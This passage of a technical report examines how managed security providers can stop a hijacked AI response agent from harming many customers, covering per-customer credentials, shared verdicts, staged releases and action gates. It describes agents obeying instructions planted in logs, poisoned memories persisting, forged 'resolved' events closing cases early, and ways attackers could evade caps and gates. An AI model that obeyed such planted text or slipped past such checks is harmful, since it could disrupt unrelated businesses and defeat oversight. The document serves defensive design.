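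The model makes the same mistake in both designs. In the second, the attacker can still harm the garden centre, for example by getting the agent to isolate the tills or close the alert about him. But the harm can't spread to other customers by this path as long as the software that ties the run to the garden centre works.

CrowdStrike's MCP server comes closer to the second design. According to CrowdStrike's *Flight Control (MSSP)*, the provider can name a customer when it starts the server. Every tool then acts on that customer, and nobody can switch to another until the server restarts. A provider with several customers runs a separate server for each.

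Providers could still undo this protection by accident. The server logs in with the credentials of the provider's parent account, so an agent that could read the server's settings might gain access to every customer. Naming a customer is also optional, and without one the server works on the parent account. An agent connected to several of these servers can again choose between customers by choosing a server. A provider could avoid these problems by keeping the server's settings out of the agent's reach, refusing to start a server without a named customer, and connecting each run to only one server.

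### What delegation schemes keep apart

Providers mostly reach customers' systems through access schemes built by large software companies. These schemes limit what a provider may do in each customer's systems, but they don't necessarily stop an agent working for one customer from acting in another's.

| Scheme | What it keeps apart | What the provider's side can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Lighthouse | The Azure resources a customer delegates, from its staff accounts and Microsoft 365 | Manage all customers' delegated resources from one console |
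| Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) | Each customer's grant of specific roles | Use those roles at every customer that has granted them |
| CrowdStrike Flight Control | Each customer's account and its own policies | See and search all customers, and share policies with them |

With Azure Lighthouse, a customer delegates chosen parts of its Microsoft cloud, which can include the log workspaces of Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. The provider's staff use their own logins and don't need accounts at the customer. Microsoft's *delegated access* explains that only the provider's sign-in rules apply to them, so a customer can't impose stricter ones. Microsoft doesn't let customers delegate the Owner role, which gives full control, and it blocks almost all rights to give other people access. It also blocks roles with direct access to stored data, but warns that one permitted role, for managing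 virtual machines, can fetch keys that open a customer's storage. A provider therefore has to check what each role allows before giving it to an agent.

Lighthouse is designed to make it easy to move between customers, but this is a hazard when an agent uses it. Microsoft says providers can work in their customers' Sentinel workspaces as if these were their own. Some of Microsoft's AI tools for Sentinel take the workspace as an optional argument, so if a login covers many workspaces, the model may again end up choosing the customer.

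GDAP also covers staff accounts and Microsoft 365. Before GDAP, a provider could hold the Global Administrator role at a customer indefinitely, according to Microsoft's *Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) API overview*. Under GDAP, each customer must explicitly grant narrower access that expires, which Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)* calls "granular and time-bound". Entra Tenant Governance, a newer product built on GDAP, has the provider's staff sign in to each customer separately, under that customer's sign-in rules.

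That helps when a person does the work. An agent would probably log in as an application, and Tenant Governance creates an identity for the application with the same permissions at each customer. A hijacked agent may then be able to access every customer with one credential, even if its permissions at each are narrow. Datadog's researchers exploited a similar weakness when they used a shared template's credential to take over a subsidiary's agent.

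In CrowdStrike's scheme, the provider has a parent account and each customer has a child account. CrowdStrike's *Endpoint Security* (2024) shows that the provider can use the parent account to view every customer's detections and search all their events. Policies made in a child account stay there, but child accounts can use policies made in the parent account, so a bad parent policy could affect many customers at once. The provider can limit its staff to certain groups of customers. An agent that investigates single alerts does not need the parent login, and a provider should not give it access.

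Sellers describe nearly all AI security platforms as "multi-tenant", but that label is little evidence that each agent run is tied to one customer. D3 Security's *The Best Agentic SOC Platforms for MSSPs in 2026* distinguishes a filter on a shared screen, separate workspaces on shared infrastructure, and full isolation of each customer's data. D3 ranks its own product first and puts it in the top category, but the distinction is useful because a filter changes what an analyst sees, while an agent's credential may still work for every customer.

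### Where the separation fails

A coordinating agent that holds every customer's credentials defeats the separation between the agents below it. The garden centre's agent can't access the clinic's systems, but its report can lead the coordinator to act on them. AiSOC, an open-source platform for security agents, separates customers within its database but also has a parent console for delegating actions across them. Whether an agent could misuse that console depends on who or what can operate it.

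A safer design gives the coordinator no customer credentials. The coordinator may only request that the launcher open a run for the clinic, and that run looks for evidence in the clinic's own records before it acts. A false claim from the garden centre would lead only to an unnecessary investigation, unless the attacker had also planted evidence at the clinic.

Emergency accounts are harder to confine. A provider needs a way in when the system that issues credentials breaks down, or when an intruder has locked out the usual administrators. Such an account has to bypass some normal checks and is most useful if it works everywhere. The provider should reserve it for people and store its credential where no agent can read it.

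Temporary access with approval can reduce the need for such accounts. Azure Lighthouse lets a provider's staff take on stronger roles when they need them, with up to ten people or groups as approvers. The approvers all belong to the provider, so the customer has no say in whether a request is approved.

Support tools such as backup systems, vulnerability scanners and ticketing systems can also reach across customers, because they often use a single login for all customers. *CrowdStrike Flight Control* describes a platform sold by Praetorian that connects once through a provider's parent account, finds every child account, and sets up a separate connection to each. It imports lists of computers and their weaknesses, so the more likely harm is a leak. A backup tool that can overwrite a customer's files is far more dangerous, and the theft of ConnectWise's backup credential in October showed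 how far one such login can reach. If an agent can call a tool like this, the tool becomes another confused deputy, and its calls need to pass through the same gate.

The procedure also relies on correct labels. When someone installs CrowdStrike's sensor on a computer, they enter an identifier that assigns the computer to a customer, according to documentation from the software company NinjaOne. If a technician sets up a new computer at the clinic with the garden centre's identifier, the provider's inventory will list it as the garden centre's, and every later check will use the wrong customer. An agent working for the garden centre could then isolate the clinic's computer with a valid credential.

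Providers can catch many of these errors by comparing the label with something the installer didn't type, such as the company domain the computer belongs to or the customer's own equipment list. Until the two match, the provider can require a person to approve actions on that computer.

An attacker could also mislabel a computer on purpose. If he obtained the clinic's installation identifier, he might be able to enrol his own machine as one of the clinic's and write whatever he liked into the clinic's telemetry. He could then try to hijack the clinic's own agent run, and a credential limited to the clinic would not stop him.

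### What the separation costs

A provider with 300 customers that followed CrowdStrike's design would need 300 servers running all the time, or a new one for each alert. Starting servers on demand uses less computing power but delays every response. AWS's approach is probably cheaper, because customers share machines and only the sessions are separate. The provider also can't put several customers' alerts in one prompt, so it pays to process the same instructions again in every run, though this should be a small part of the bill for long investigations.

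Separating customers can also change who pays. Microsoft says that a provider using its AI assistant, Security Copilot, with customers' Entra, Defender, Purview or Intune products must sign in to each customer's tenant and use computing capacity that customer has bought. D3 Security, which charges a flat subscription and so has an interest in criticizing other pricing, warns that per-investigation pricing gives providers a reason to filter out alerts before they reach the agent. Per-run pricing would similarly give them a reason to combine customers in one run.

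Upkeep may cost more than computing because each customer needs its own role, identifier, expiry date and tests. In its survey, Praetorian found vendors that got the setup form right but later let customers edit the identifier. With Entra Tenant Governance, a provider that wants different staff-account roles must ask each customer to approve the change, which is slow but gives customers a chance to refuse.

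The biggest drawback is that an agent can't investigate across customers. An attacker who breaks into the garden centre may also have broken into the law firm, but an agent confined to the garden centre can't check. Huntress found 20 more compromised accounts by starting from one criminal's machine. Microsoft promotes searches across many customers as a benefit of its console for security providers, and CrowdStrike's parent account also offers them.

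A provider can keep much of this ability by separating the search from the action. A search service with read-only access to all customers would accept only simple queries, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint. It would send the launcher a list of customers with a match, without any log text. The launcher would then open a new run for each listed customer, with its own credential and evidence. The attacker's planted text would stay at the garden centre, and a false match would lead to an investigation rather than an isolation.

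Separating runs by customer is worthwhile for an agent that can isolate computers or disable accounts, because a single wrong action could otherwise shut down a business that had nothing to do with the case. The argument is weaker for an agent that only reads records and drafts reports for analysts, although such an agent could still leak one customer's data to another. Separate runs don't protect customers from a false verdict that the provider shares with all of them.

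## Controlling verdicts and rules shared between customers

A provider that confines each agent run to one customer may still share the run's conclusions, including false verdicts, with all its other customers. It also has to control which conclusions it shares, what they can trigger, and how it withdraws them.

Sharing no verdicts or rules between customers would avoid the problem, but the provider could no longer use an attack on one customer to protect the rest. Outside sources can't fully replace that information, so an attack on one customer may be the only warning the others get. *A different cup of TI?* compared two leading sellers of threat intelligence, which includes lists of addresses, file fingerprints and other traces of known attackers. Even for 22 attacker groups that both sellers claimed to track, the lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. The few shared entries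 appeared on one seller's list about a month before the other's.

### How Swimlane's cache works

In July 2026, the American automation company Swimlane launched a product for managed security providers. Each customer has its own tenant, where the software investigates that customer's alerts, and a central tenant gives the provider an overview. Swimlane (2026) advertises that an alert enriched for one customer becomes "instant context for the rest". Enriching an alert means checking with outside services whether its addresses, domains and file fingerprints have a bad reputation.

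Swimlane's *AI SOC for MSSP* and Swimlane's *Configure Custom Assets* describe the process. At the example provider it would run like this:

1. An alert arrives in the garden centre's tenant, and the software picks out the addresses, domains and files involved.
2. The software looks them up with services such as VirusTotal and combines the answers into a weighted score. By default, a score of 600 or more means malicious, and zero or less means benign.
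3. The garden centre's tenant writes the full record to a cache in the central tenant.
4. When the same address turns up at the clinic, the clinic's tenant does not look it up again, because the cache already holds it.
5. If a record seems out of date, the provider can mark it so that a customer's tenant looks it up afresh.

The cache keeps only one record per address or file, according to Swimlane's *AI SOC for MSSP Release Notes*. This saves the provider from paying for the same lookup hundreds of times, but the result of one customer's lookup is then used for every customer.

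A false record could therefore mislead many customers. This is an inference from the published design, and nobody appears to have reported such a flaw in the product. The design makes the simplest attack difficult because the score comes from outside services. If malware at the garden centre contacted an innocent address, that address's score would not change. The attacker would have to mislead those services too, or steal the access token that lets a tenant write to the cache.

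A false "benign" record might be easier to arrange. A newly rented server has no reputation yet. If the software gives unknown addresses a score of zero, the attacker could have the garden centre's tenant look up his server while it is still clean, then use the server against the clinic a week later. Whether this would work also depends on how soon the provider refreshes old records.

### A record without a name can still be false

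In MSSP Alert's *Swimlane’s AI SOC targets the MSSP margin problem*, Swimlane's chief executive, Cody Cornell, said that only "unattributed threat indicators and their verdicts" move between customers, with no customer's identity attached. Case details stay in each customer's tenant, where only that customer and the provider can see them.

This protects confidentiality, since the clinic doesn't learn that someone attacked the garden centre. But a false claim that an address is malicious does the same damage whether or not it carries the garden centre's name.

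Removing the name can make the error harder to correct. An analyst who doubts the record needs to know which program contacted the address and on whose computer. If the provider later discovers that an intruder had been forging the garden centre's logs, it has to find every verdict based on them. Without a record of where each verdict came from, it can only discard everything from that period or leave the false verdicts in place.

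A provider can hide a finding's origin from customers and still record it internally. Bassill describes such a design for EmilyAI, a security product he helps to build. It strips identifying details from a finding before sharing it, but logs which customer the finding came from, when, and under which policy. The log is tamper-evident, so an intruder can't rewrite it without detection. EmilyAI also shares a pattern only after it has appeared at a minimum number of customers. Bassill's reason is privacy, because a pattern seen at many customers doesn't identify any one of them. The threshold should also make false evidence harder to spread, but only if the customers it counts are independent of one another.

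### Fabricated evidence in the antivirus industry

Outsiders have caused harm through shared verdicts before, without AI agents. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined part of their printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's research on malicious software, explained in a 2015 Reuters report that someone had inserted bad code into a copy of the legitimate printer file. Microsoft had classed the altered copy as malicious, and its antivirus program also quarantined the real file because the two were so similar.

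Batchelder needed about six hours to work this out. Over the following months, his team found thousands of other harmless files that someone had altered to look malicious. Avast and AVG, two other antivirus companies, also found doctored files. Two former employees of the Russian company Kaspersky Lab said it had run a campaign like this against its rivals. Kaspersky strongly denied this, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer file.

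The printer case is the closest known precedent for a false shared verdict. An outsider fabricated evidence, a security company drew the wrong conclusion, and its product acted on customers who had no connection with the outsider. The case shows that a false verdict, once reached, can affect unrelated customers. It doesn't show that a response agent would make the same mistake, because the evidence was a file rather than a customer's logs.

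### Two faults that needed no attacker

Ordinary errors give a better idea of the possible scale. On 24 April 2017, the American antivirus company Webroot distributed a faulty rule for 13 minutes. Webroot (2017) told its customers that its software had then quarantined legitimate programs, which stopped working. SecurityWeek reported that the software also flagged Windows files signed by Microsoft and blocked Facebook as a phishing site. Nobody outside the company knows how many computers the fault affected, but Webroot claimed 30 million users, according to techpartner.news' *Webroot false positive blocks Windows files*.

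Webroot soon corrected the verdicts on its own servers, but this did not restore the quarantined programs. Two days later, after a trial with managed service providers, it released a repair program for business customers. In Webroot's support thread *W32.Trojan.Gen. False Positive Fix* (2017), one provider with 138 sites reported on 27 April that some commands from 24 and 25 April had still not reached its computers. Another put its clients' losses from downtime at tens of thousands of dollars. Webroot later added safeguards and expanded its systems so that its console could handle the surge of commands that follows a fault.

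CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 did far more damage. The company sent new detection rules to its EDR software on Windows. The rules expected 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch went unnoticed through testing and several releases. The new rules looked for a specific value there, which made the software read past the end of its data and crash Windows.

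CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) dates the bad file to 04:09 UTC and its replacement to 05:27. More than eight million devices crashed in those 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Replacing the file did not help computers that crashed again before they could download the new one. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

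CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the changes that followed. The software now checks how many values it has before it reads them, and CrowdStrike now tests every new set of rules instead of relying on an earlier test of the same type. New rules that pass a first trial go to larger and larger groups of computers. CrowdStrike watches each group for problems such as crashes or a jump in false alarms, and withdraws the rules if it finds any. Customers can also choose where and when they receive updates.

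Both faults spread in minutes and took days to repair. A hijacked agent's false verdict could spread through the same kind of channel.

### From one customer's finding to a shared block

A provider can keep the benefit of early warning by sharing a finding immediately but delaying the block. The procedure below uses an internet address as an example.

1. Record the evidence and the customer it came from, where only the provider can see them.
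2. Block the address at that customer, and ask the agents of other customers to look for related activity in their own records.
3. Wait for confirmation from unrelated customers or from outside sources before blocking the address everywhere.
4. Compare the address with a list of services that customers depend on, and send any match to an analyst.
5. Set a date on which the block expires.
6. Apply the block at a few customers first, then at larger groups.
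7. Withdraw it automatically if its evidence proves false or it starts to disrupt legitimate work.

Step 2 reduces the harm from waiting, because the other customers get a warning straight away. But an attacker could also use it to waste the provider's time. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) suggests that attackers could hide a real warning among many false ones. The provider should therefore limit how many unconfirmed findings from one customer's data can go to the others.

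A "safe" verdict needs stricter treatment, because nobody complains when an agent wrongly closes a case. *AgentLSD* (2026) warns that forged "resolved" events in security logs can make an agent close a case too early, and advises developers to require independent evidence before the agent closes it. A provider could follow this advice by never letting one customer's "safe" verdict close a case at another. An exception for files with a known publisher's valid signature would avoid much of the repeated investigation.

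### A two-customer rule

Suppose the example provider blocks an address everywhere only after two customers have each found malware contacting it within seven days. The table compares this rule with blocking after one finding. In the first row, a criminal attacks the garden centre at 10:00, the law firm at 14:00 and the clinic at 16:00, using the same server each time. In the other two rows, the attacker wants the provider to block the innocent software service that the law firm and the clinic both use.

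| Situation | Block after one customer's finding | Block after two customers' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack on all three in turn | Only the garden centre is hit | The garden centre and the law firm are hit |
| Forged evidence at the garden centre | The law firm and the clinic lose the service | Only the garden centre blocks it, and the finding lapses after seven days |
| Forged evidence at the garden centre and a fourth customer | The law firm and the clinic lose the service | They lose it as soon as the second finding arrives |

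Each customer needs its own evidence of harm, such as malware that contacts the software service's address. The law firm and the clinic use the service every day, so its address appears throughout their logs. If the provider counted that traffic as confirmation, the false verdict would pass the test because so many customers use the service.

When the threat is real and the provider detects each attack as it happens, the two-customer rule leads to one more victim than blocking after the first finding. If *m* customers are attacked in turn, blocking after one finding spares *m* − 1 of them, and the two-customer rule spares *m* − 2. With ten customers, the rule spares eight instead of nine, but with two customers, it spares none instead of one. The number of extra victims grows if the provider misses the second attack. If the criminal uses a new server for each victim, the delay does no harm,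 because blocking the old server would not have helped anyone.

The extra victim may suffer badly. The law firm's best protection in the four hours between the first two attacks is the request to check its own records. If its agent finds the malware early, or an analyst blocks the address there without waiting, the rule may do the firm no harm. Bassill concedes that an indicator is most useful to other customers before it reaches them, and says different types of indicator need different thresholds. A provider might block a file after one finding if no customer has ever used it legitimately, but require more evidence for an address that several customers visit.

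Confirmation from an outside source could replace confirmation from a second victim, but it often comes too late. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues found that one threat intelligence provider published its indicators 30 days after the attackers' activity had peaked.

### When one attacker controls both customers

In the last row of the table, the attacker defeats the rule by breaking into the garden centre, signing up as a customer under an invented company name, and running the same malware in both places. To sign up, he might need only a free trial, like the one that gave a criminal access to Huntress's monitoring software in 2025.

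Requiring five customers instead of two would make things harder for an attacker, but it would also allow more victims in a real attack. It would be better to count only customers that one attacker would have trouble controlling together. The provider could exclude trial accounts and recent sign-ups, and count companies with the same owner as one customer.

It should also count all the customers of one managed service provider as a single witness. In the Kaseya attack, each compromised provider gave the attackers access to roughly 13 to 25 businesses on average. An attacker inside one such provider's remote management tool could therefore satisfy even a ten-customer rule with evidence from real, long-standing customers.

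Two honest customers can also produce the same wrong verdict. If the same model investigates for both, it may misread a harmless program the same way twice, so its second verdict adds little evidence. An analyst or a different kind of test would confirm the first verdict better.

In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested a two-source rule for an agent's own recommendations. Their system labels each piece of evidence with its source and level of trust, removes text that looks like instructions, and blocks high-risk actions unless the agent cites two different sources. They gave four models 64 response tasks each, all containing planted text. Failure rates fell from 6–13% without the defence to 0–5% with it. Because the defence combined several measures, the results don't show how much the two-source rule contributed. An intruder who can write to both a log and a support ticket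 could presumably supply both sources.

Outside sources may not be independent either. VirusTotal passes information about suspicious files to security companies. In an experiment that Kaspersky publicised in 2010, ten harmless files appeared there with a report that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within about ten days, up to 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky's rival Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory. Seven products flagged them at first, and half the products did a week later, Dr.Web's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015). A provider that counted each product as a separate confirmation would have become more confident as the error spread.

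Providers can look for such copying. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, tracked programs as they moved between security companies by giving the programs specially marked network indicators. A provider might use a similar method to learn which of its sources repeat one another, and then count those sources as one.

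### Protected services and expiry dates

A list of protected services stops the most damaging mistakes, such as blocking Microsoft's login page at every customer. Swimlane's default settings have a related list of common domains, including outlook.com and gmail.com, that the software doesn't look up. When deciding what to block, it is safer to keep collecting evidence about protected services and send it to an analyst, because criminals also use Gmail.

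No list will cover every legitimate service. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) examines systems that write their own rules for blocking attack traffic. In an allergy attack, the attacker sends such a system traffic that leads it to write a rule blocking legitimate use. The obvious defence is to test each rule against a collection of normal traffic, but Chung and Mok later devised two attacks that this defence can't stop. The attacker in the example has an easier task, because few lists would include a small software company's service. The provider can find such services by searching its customers' past traffic before it blocks an address. If the clinic's staff have used an address every working day for a year, an analyst should review the case before the provider blocks it.

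Expiry dates on shared verdicts and rules limit how long an undetected error can do harm. An internet address can pass from a criminal to an innocent business within weeks, so a block on it should expire quickly. A file's fingerprint always identifies the same file, so a verdict on it can last longer, though the verdict may still be wrong.

The provider should extend a block only if it has new evidence of harm. Once the block is in place, the clinic's firewall will record hundreds of failed attempts to reach its appointment software and label each one as contact with a malicious address. An agent that treated those records as new evidence would renew the false verdict indefinitely.

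Agent memories don't reliably fade on their own. In longer tests by Yang and colleagues, planted text influenced later tasks less over time in four of five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, the agent still did what the attacker wanted in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Shared memories therefore need expiry dates as much as blocked addresses do.

### What a staged release can catch

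A small first group would probably have caught CrowdStrike's fault, since the new rules crashed Windows computers of every kind. A false verdict may harm only the few customers that use a particular service. If a share *s* of customers use it and the provider picks *n* customers at random for the first group, the chance that the group includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If 2% of customers use a service, a first group of ten customers has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of a hundred has an 87% chance. Even then, someone has to notice the problem before the provider moves on to the next group, and the clinic's appointment software might fail on a Saturday, when nobody is using it.

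The provider can improve these odds with a dry run, in which customers' systems record what the new rule would have blocked but let the traffic through. A dry run at every customer would reveal that the law firm and the clinic depend on the address, without interrupting either. Dry runs are especially useful for broad detection rules and playbook steps, whose effects are harder to predict than those of a single blocked address. However, a real attack would also get through during the dry run.

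### Withdrawing a false verdict

To withdraw a verdict automatically, the provider needs to know everything that depends on it. Each block, closed case and detection rule should carry a reference to the evidence behind it. If the provider finds that an intruder forged the garden centre's logs, its software can lift the blocks based on those logs and reopen the cases that agents closed because of them. A verdict can stay if enough independent evidence supports it.

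If a few reports of disruption are enough to lift a block everywhere, the attacker may also fake them to free his own server. One customer's complaint should therefore suspend the block only for that customer, and an analyst should decide whether to lift it for the others.

Withdrawal can also fail because the message doesn't arrive, as happened to customers of Webroot and CrowdStrike. When the provider blocks an address, it can include an expiry date, so that each customer's firewall lifts the block unless the provider renews it. The clinic would then get its appointment software back even if the provider's console were overloaded. Quarantined files and crashed computers would still need active repair.

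Memories are the hardest to withdraw because agents copy and reword them. Yang and colleagues examined the later tasks in which refined attack text resurfaced with the memory system A-MEM. In about 63% of those tasks, at least some of the text came from later copies.

Storing less of the original text helps somewhat. Mem0, which extracts individual facts from each session, kept the unrefined attack text in 61% of series, compared with about 98% or more for the other four systems. When Yang and colleagues refined the text to suit Mem0, the share rose to 77%. A provider can reduce the risk further by giving each customer's agent a private memory and having an analyst approve any lesson before it enters shared memory. If a lesson later proves false, the provider can withdraw it and search the private memories of the agents that used it.

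## Limiting how many customers one hijack can reach

Separate credentials for each customer and controls on shared verdicts close the known paths between customers. The provider may still have missed one, such as a backup tool whose login works for every customer. It can limit the damage by capping how many customers an agent's actions can affect before a person steps in.

### A rough estimate for 400 customers

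Suppose a provider has 400 customers, and an attacker plants text in their logs 20 times. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of hijacking the agent, the formula used earlier puts the chance of at least one success at

$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

The provider is unlikely to know *p* for its own agent, so this example uses two values from LogJack. If *p* is 8.8%, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 copied the planted command, the chance over 20 attempts is 84%. That rate is uncertain, and Shah's range of 4.9% to 14.2% gives a chance between 63% and 95%. If *p* is 2.3%, which is Shah's upper limit for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and not a measured rate, the chance is 37%.

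Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the risk, though it could also understate it if an attacker learns from each failure. Newer models may also be much harder to hijack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test in which planted instructions succeeded against its latest models in 0.09% of attempts without extra safeguards. At that rate, 20 attempts would have less than a 2% chance of at least one success. But those attacks were developed against an older model and did not imitate security logs.

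The attacker also chooses the number of attempts. To keep the chance of at least one success below 5%, a provider would need *p* under about 0.26% for 20 attempts and under 0.026% for 200.

The number of customers harmed, *N*, has a separate limit:

$$N \le \min(R, A)$$

Here *R* is the number of customers the agent can reach, and *A* is the number it acts on before someone stops it. Suppose the provider's staff need 30 minutes to notice and stop the agent. If it went from one customer to the next at Sophos's pace of 89 seconds per automated response, it would act on 20 customers in that time.

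| Design | Most customers harmed in 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Shared login, one customer after another | 20 |
| Shared login, 20 runs in parallel | 400 |
| Shared login, cap of three customers an hour | 3 |
| Credential that works for one customer | 1 |

The figure in the first row is probably too low, because the 89 seconds include the investigation. An already hijacked agent might need only one tool call per customer. At five seconds a call, it would reach 360 customers in the same half hour. Staff may also need longer than 30 minutes, as they did in the Kaseya attack.

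Switching from a model with an 8.8% hijack rate to one with a 2.3% rate cuts the rate by about three quarters. Limiting the credential to one customer cuts the number of customers a hijack can harm from 400 to one. A provider that can make only one of these changes should limit the credential.

The cap of three customers an hour limits how fast the damage spreads. If the cap resets automatically, a hijacked agent could still harm about 24 customers in an eight-hour night. Once the agent reaches the cap, it is safer to keep it stopped until a person releases it.

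### How Agent-Lock checks each action

The agent must not be able to influence the software that enforces a cap. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, February 2026) describes Agent-Lock, an action gate for security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that handle alerts. Agent-Lock treats the agent as an untrusted operator that can only propose actions.

1. The gate removes or neutralises text that looks like instructions in untrusted log fields, and labels each field with its source.
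2. The agent submits its proposed action as a form with fixed fields. To isolate a computer, it must give the target, the reason, the risk level, the log record that supports the action, and a way to undo it.
3. An ordinary program compares the form with the organisation's records, including its equipment list, user roles, approved maintenance work and action quotas.
4. The program allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

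The equipment list sorts computers into tiers. Tier 0 contains systems whose loss could stop the whole organisation, such as the domain controller that handles logins. The gate blocks any attempt to isolate or shut down a Tier 0 system, whatever the logs contain. It also treats any computer missing from the list as Tier 0.

This default prevents some accidents, but it could protect an intruder. If he connects his own laptop to the clinic's network, the laptop won't be on the list, so the gate will block any request to isolate it. A provider could send such requests to an analyst instead.

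Quotas limit how many disruptive actions the agent can take against a computer or account within a set time. If the agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds, the gate escalates to a person. The gate also blocks a series of actions that would cut off the systems needed for monitoring or logging in.

Addington tested Agent-Lock with a GPT-4 agent on 50 artificial incidents, running each five times. In 15 of the incidents, the logs contained planted instructions or false evidence against the organisation's own systems.

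| Measure | No gate | Fixed form only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or wrong actions on the 15 adversarial incidents | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Harmful or wrong actions on 15 unusual but safe incidents | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Correct actions on 20 real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The checks added an average of 54 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the two to five seconds GPT-4 needed for each response.

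The fixed form did little by itself, because a hijacked agent can fill it in correctly. When Addington switched off the check on the source of the evidence, 8 of 10 planted instructions succeeded. That result is hard to reconcile with the violation rate of only 22% when there was no gate, unless the smaller test counted an instruction as successful if it worked in any of several runs.

Addington's proof that the agent can't disrupt a Tier 0 system assumes that the tier labels are correct, that the security tools do only what the gate expects, and that an attacker has altered at most one of the log records used in each decision. The last assumption is unrealistic for a public website, where a stranger can fill the log with requests. The Tier 0 rule should still hold because it doesn't depend on the logs, but the checks on evidence could fail if several forged records appear to support one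 another.

The experiment tested only checks on single actions, not the quotas and the rules for series of actions, which a managed security provider would need most. Even if those quotas and rules work as designed, they would limit cross-customer damage only loosely. An agent that isolates a computer every 89 seconds never takes more than three actions in a minute, and it could work through all 400 customers in about ten hours without triggering the escalation rule. At three actions a minute, it could reach 90 customers in half an hour.

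### Checking where each value came from

An action gate can also check where every value in a request came from. Nguyen's gate, described earlier, does this for every argument of a privileged action (a value the agent passes to a tool, such as the name of the computer to isolate). Suppose the garden centre's EDR software raises an alert about device 4127, and the log contains text instructing the agent to isolate the clinic's booking server as well. The gate accepts 4127 because the EDR software supplied it in the device field, but rejects the booking server because that name appears only in text the attacker could have written.

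Such a gate can be too strict if it treats every argument alike. An agent may need to quote the attacker's text in a report, but that text should never determine which computer the agent isolates. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called PACT that gives each argument a role. Untrusted text can fill the body of an email but not the recipient's address. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower of their trust levels, so rewording planted text doesn't make it trusted.

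With correct labels, PACT stopped every attack in small diagnostic tests and allowed all the legitimate work. In a larger test on everyday tasks such as email and banking, software assigned the labels. PACT stopped all attacks on the three strongest models, but the agents completed only 38% to 46% of their tasks. A provider with a short list of response tools could expect better results, since its engineers could label each argument by hand.

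The labels also have to be genuine. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested a gate that withholds risky tools until a particular value in the system's records authorises them. It found that no planted instruction succeeded while the records were intact, but 25% succeeded when the attacker could forge the authorising value.

Even a genuine value can mislead the agent. When the attacker's malware contacts an innocent software service, as in the earlier example, the EDR software correctly records the service's address in a field that the attacker's text can't alter. An origin check would therefore allow the agent to block that address, and wouldn't stop the provider from then blocking it for all its customers.

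An origin check also doesn't limit the number of targets. A hijacked agent could search the provider's inventory for every reception computer and receive 400 genuine device numbers. Each isolation request would then contain a trusted value. Fan and colleagues exclude from PACT's guarantee a similar case in which a model chooses a dangerous tool but uses only trusted values.

### Counting customers

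A provider could add a count of the customers affected to either gate. Neither Addington nor Nguyen tested this, so the design below is a proposal.

Let *C* be the set of customers where agents have already taken a disruptive action for the same cause since a person last reset the count. The gate allows a new action *a* only if

$$|C \cup \{\text{owner}(\text{target}(a))\}| \le 3$$

The limit counts customers, using the provider's inventory to identify who owns each computer. A second action at a customer already counted doesn't raise the total, so the agent can keep containing an attack there. If it has acted at the garden centre, the law firm and the clinic, its request to isolate a computer at a fourth customer waits for a person's approval.

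The cause of an action is the evidence or instruction behind it, such as one customer's logs, a shared verdict or a playbook. The gate must count actions by cause, because counting by agent run would miss the most dangerous cases. If the provider shares a false verdict, 400 separate runs may each act at one customer with a valid credential, and the count for each run would be only one. The gate must also count actions by ordinary software that follows the verdict, such as a firewall that blocks a listed address.

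An attacker could also create many causes at once by sending the same malicious request to the websites of all 400 customers, which would plant the same text in 400 logs. If the agent read every log and *p* were 8.8%, he could expect to hijack about 35 runs, each apparently responding to evidence from its own customer. A second limit, on disruptive actions across the whole provider, would contain the damage. The provider could base this limit on its own history. For example, if it has never had to take disruptive action at more than eight customers in an hour, it might require a person's approval from the ninth customer onward.

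The two limits need different settings because several customers can come under real attack at the same time. A provider with 40,000 customers may have to isolate computers at dozens of them in an hour for unrelated reasons. A provider-wide limit of three customers would leave most of them waiting.

If 20 parallel runs check a badly built counter at the same moment, all of them may read zero and go ahead. The gate therefore has to reserve a place for each new customer before it releases the action, and make any further requests wait.

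The gate should also respond to repeated refusals, which may indicate a hijacked agent. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a model followed planted instructions and twice tried to transfer money to an attacker. After denying three requests, the software locked the agent for 300 seconds. A security provider would need a longer lock. It should also apply the lock to every run with the same cause, because otherwise the next run would start with no refusals on record.

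An attacker could turn the cap against the provider by staging noisy incidents at three small customers to use up the allowance, then attacking the clinic while the agent waits for approval. Counting by cause makes this harder, because an alert from the clinic's own computers starts a new count. The attacker could still exhaust the provider-wide limit. Requests above a limit should therefore go to an analyst at once, with the most urgent first, rather than fail.

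### What an agent may do alone

Shah recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights. A response agent that needs approval for every change would lose much of its speed. A provider could therefore let the agent make some changes without approval, but only at a limited number of customers.

| Rule | Actions |
|---|---|
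| Run freely | Read the customer's records, collect evidence, open a case, raise its severity |
| Run alone at up to three customers per cause | Isolate an ordinary computer, end a user's sessions, block an address for one customer |
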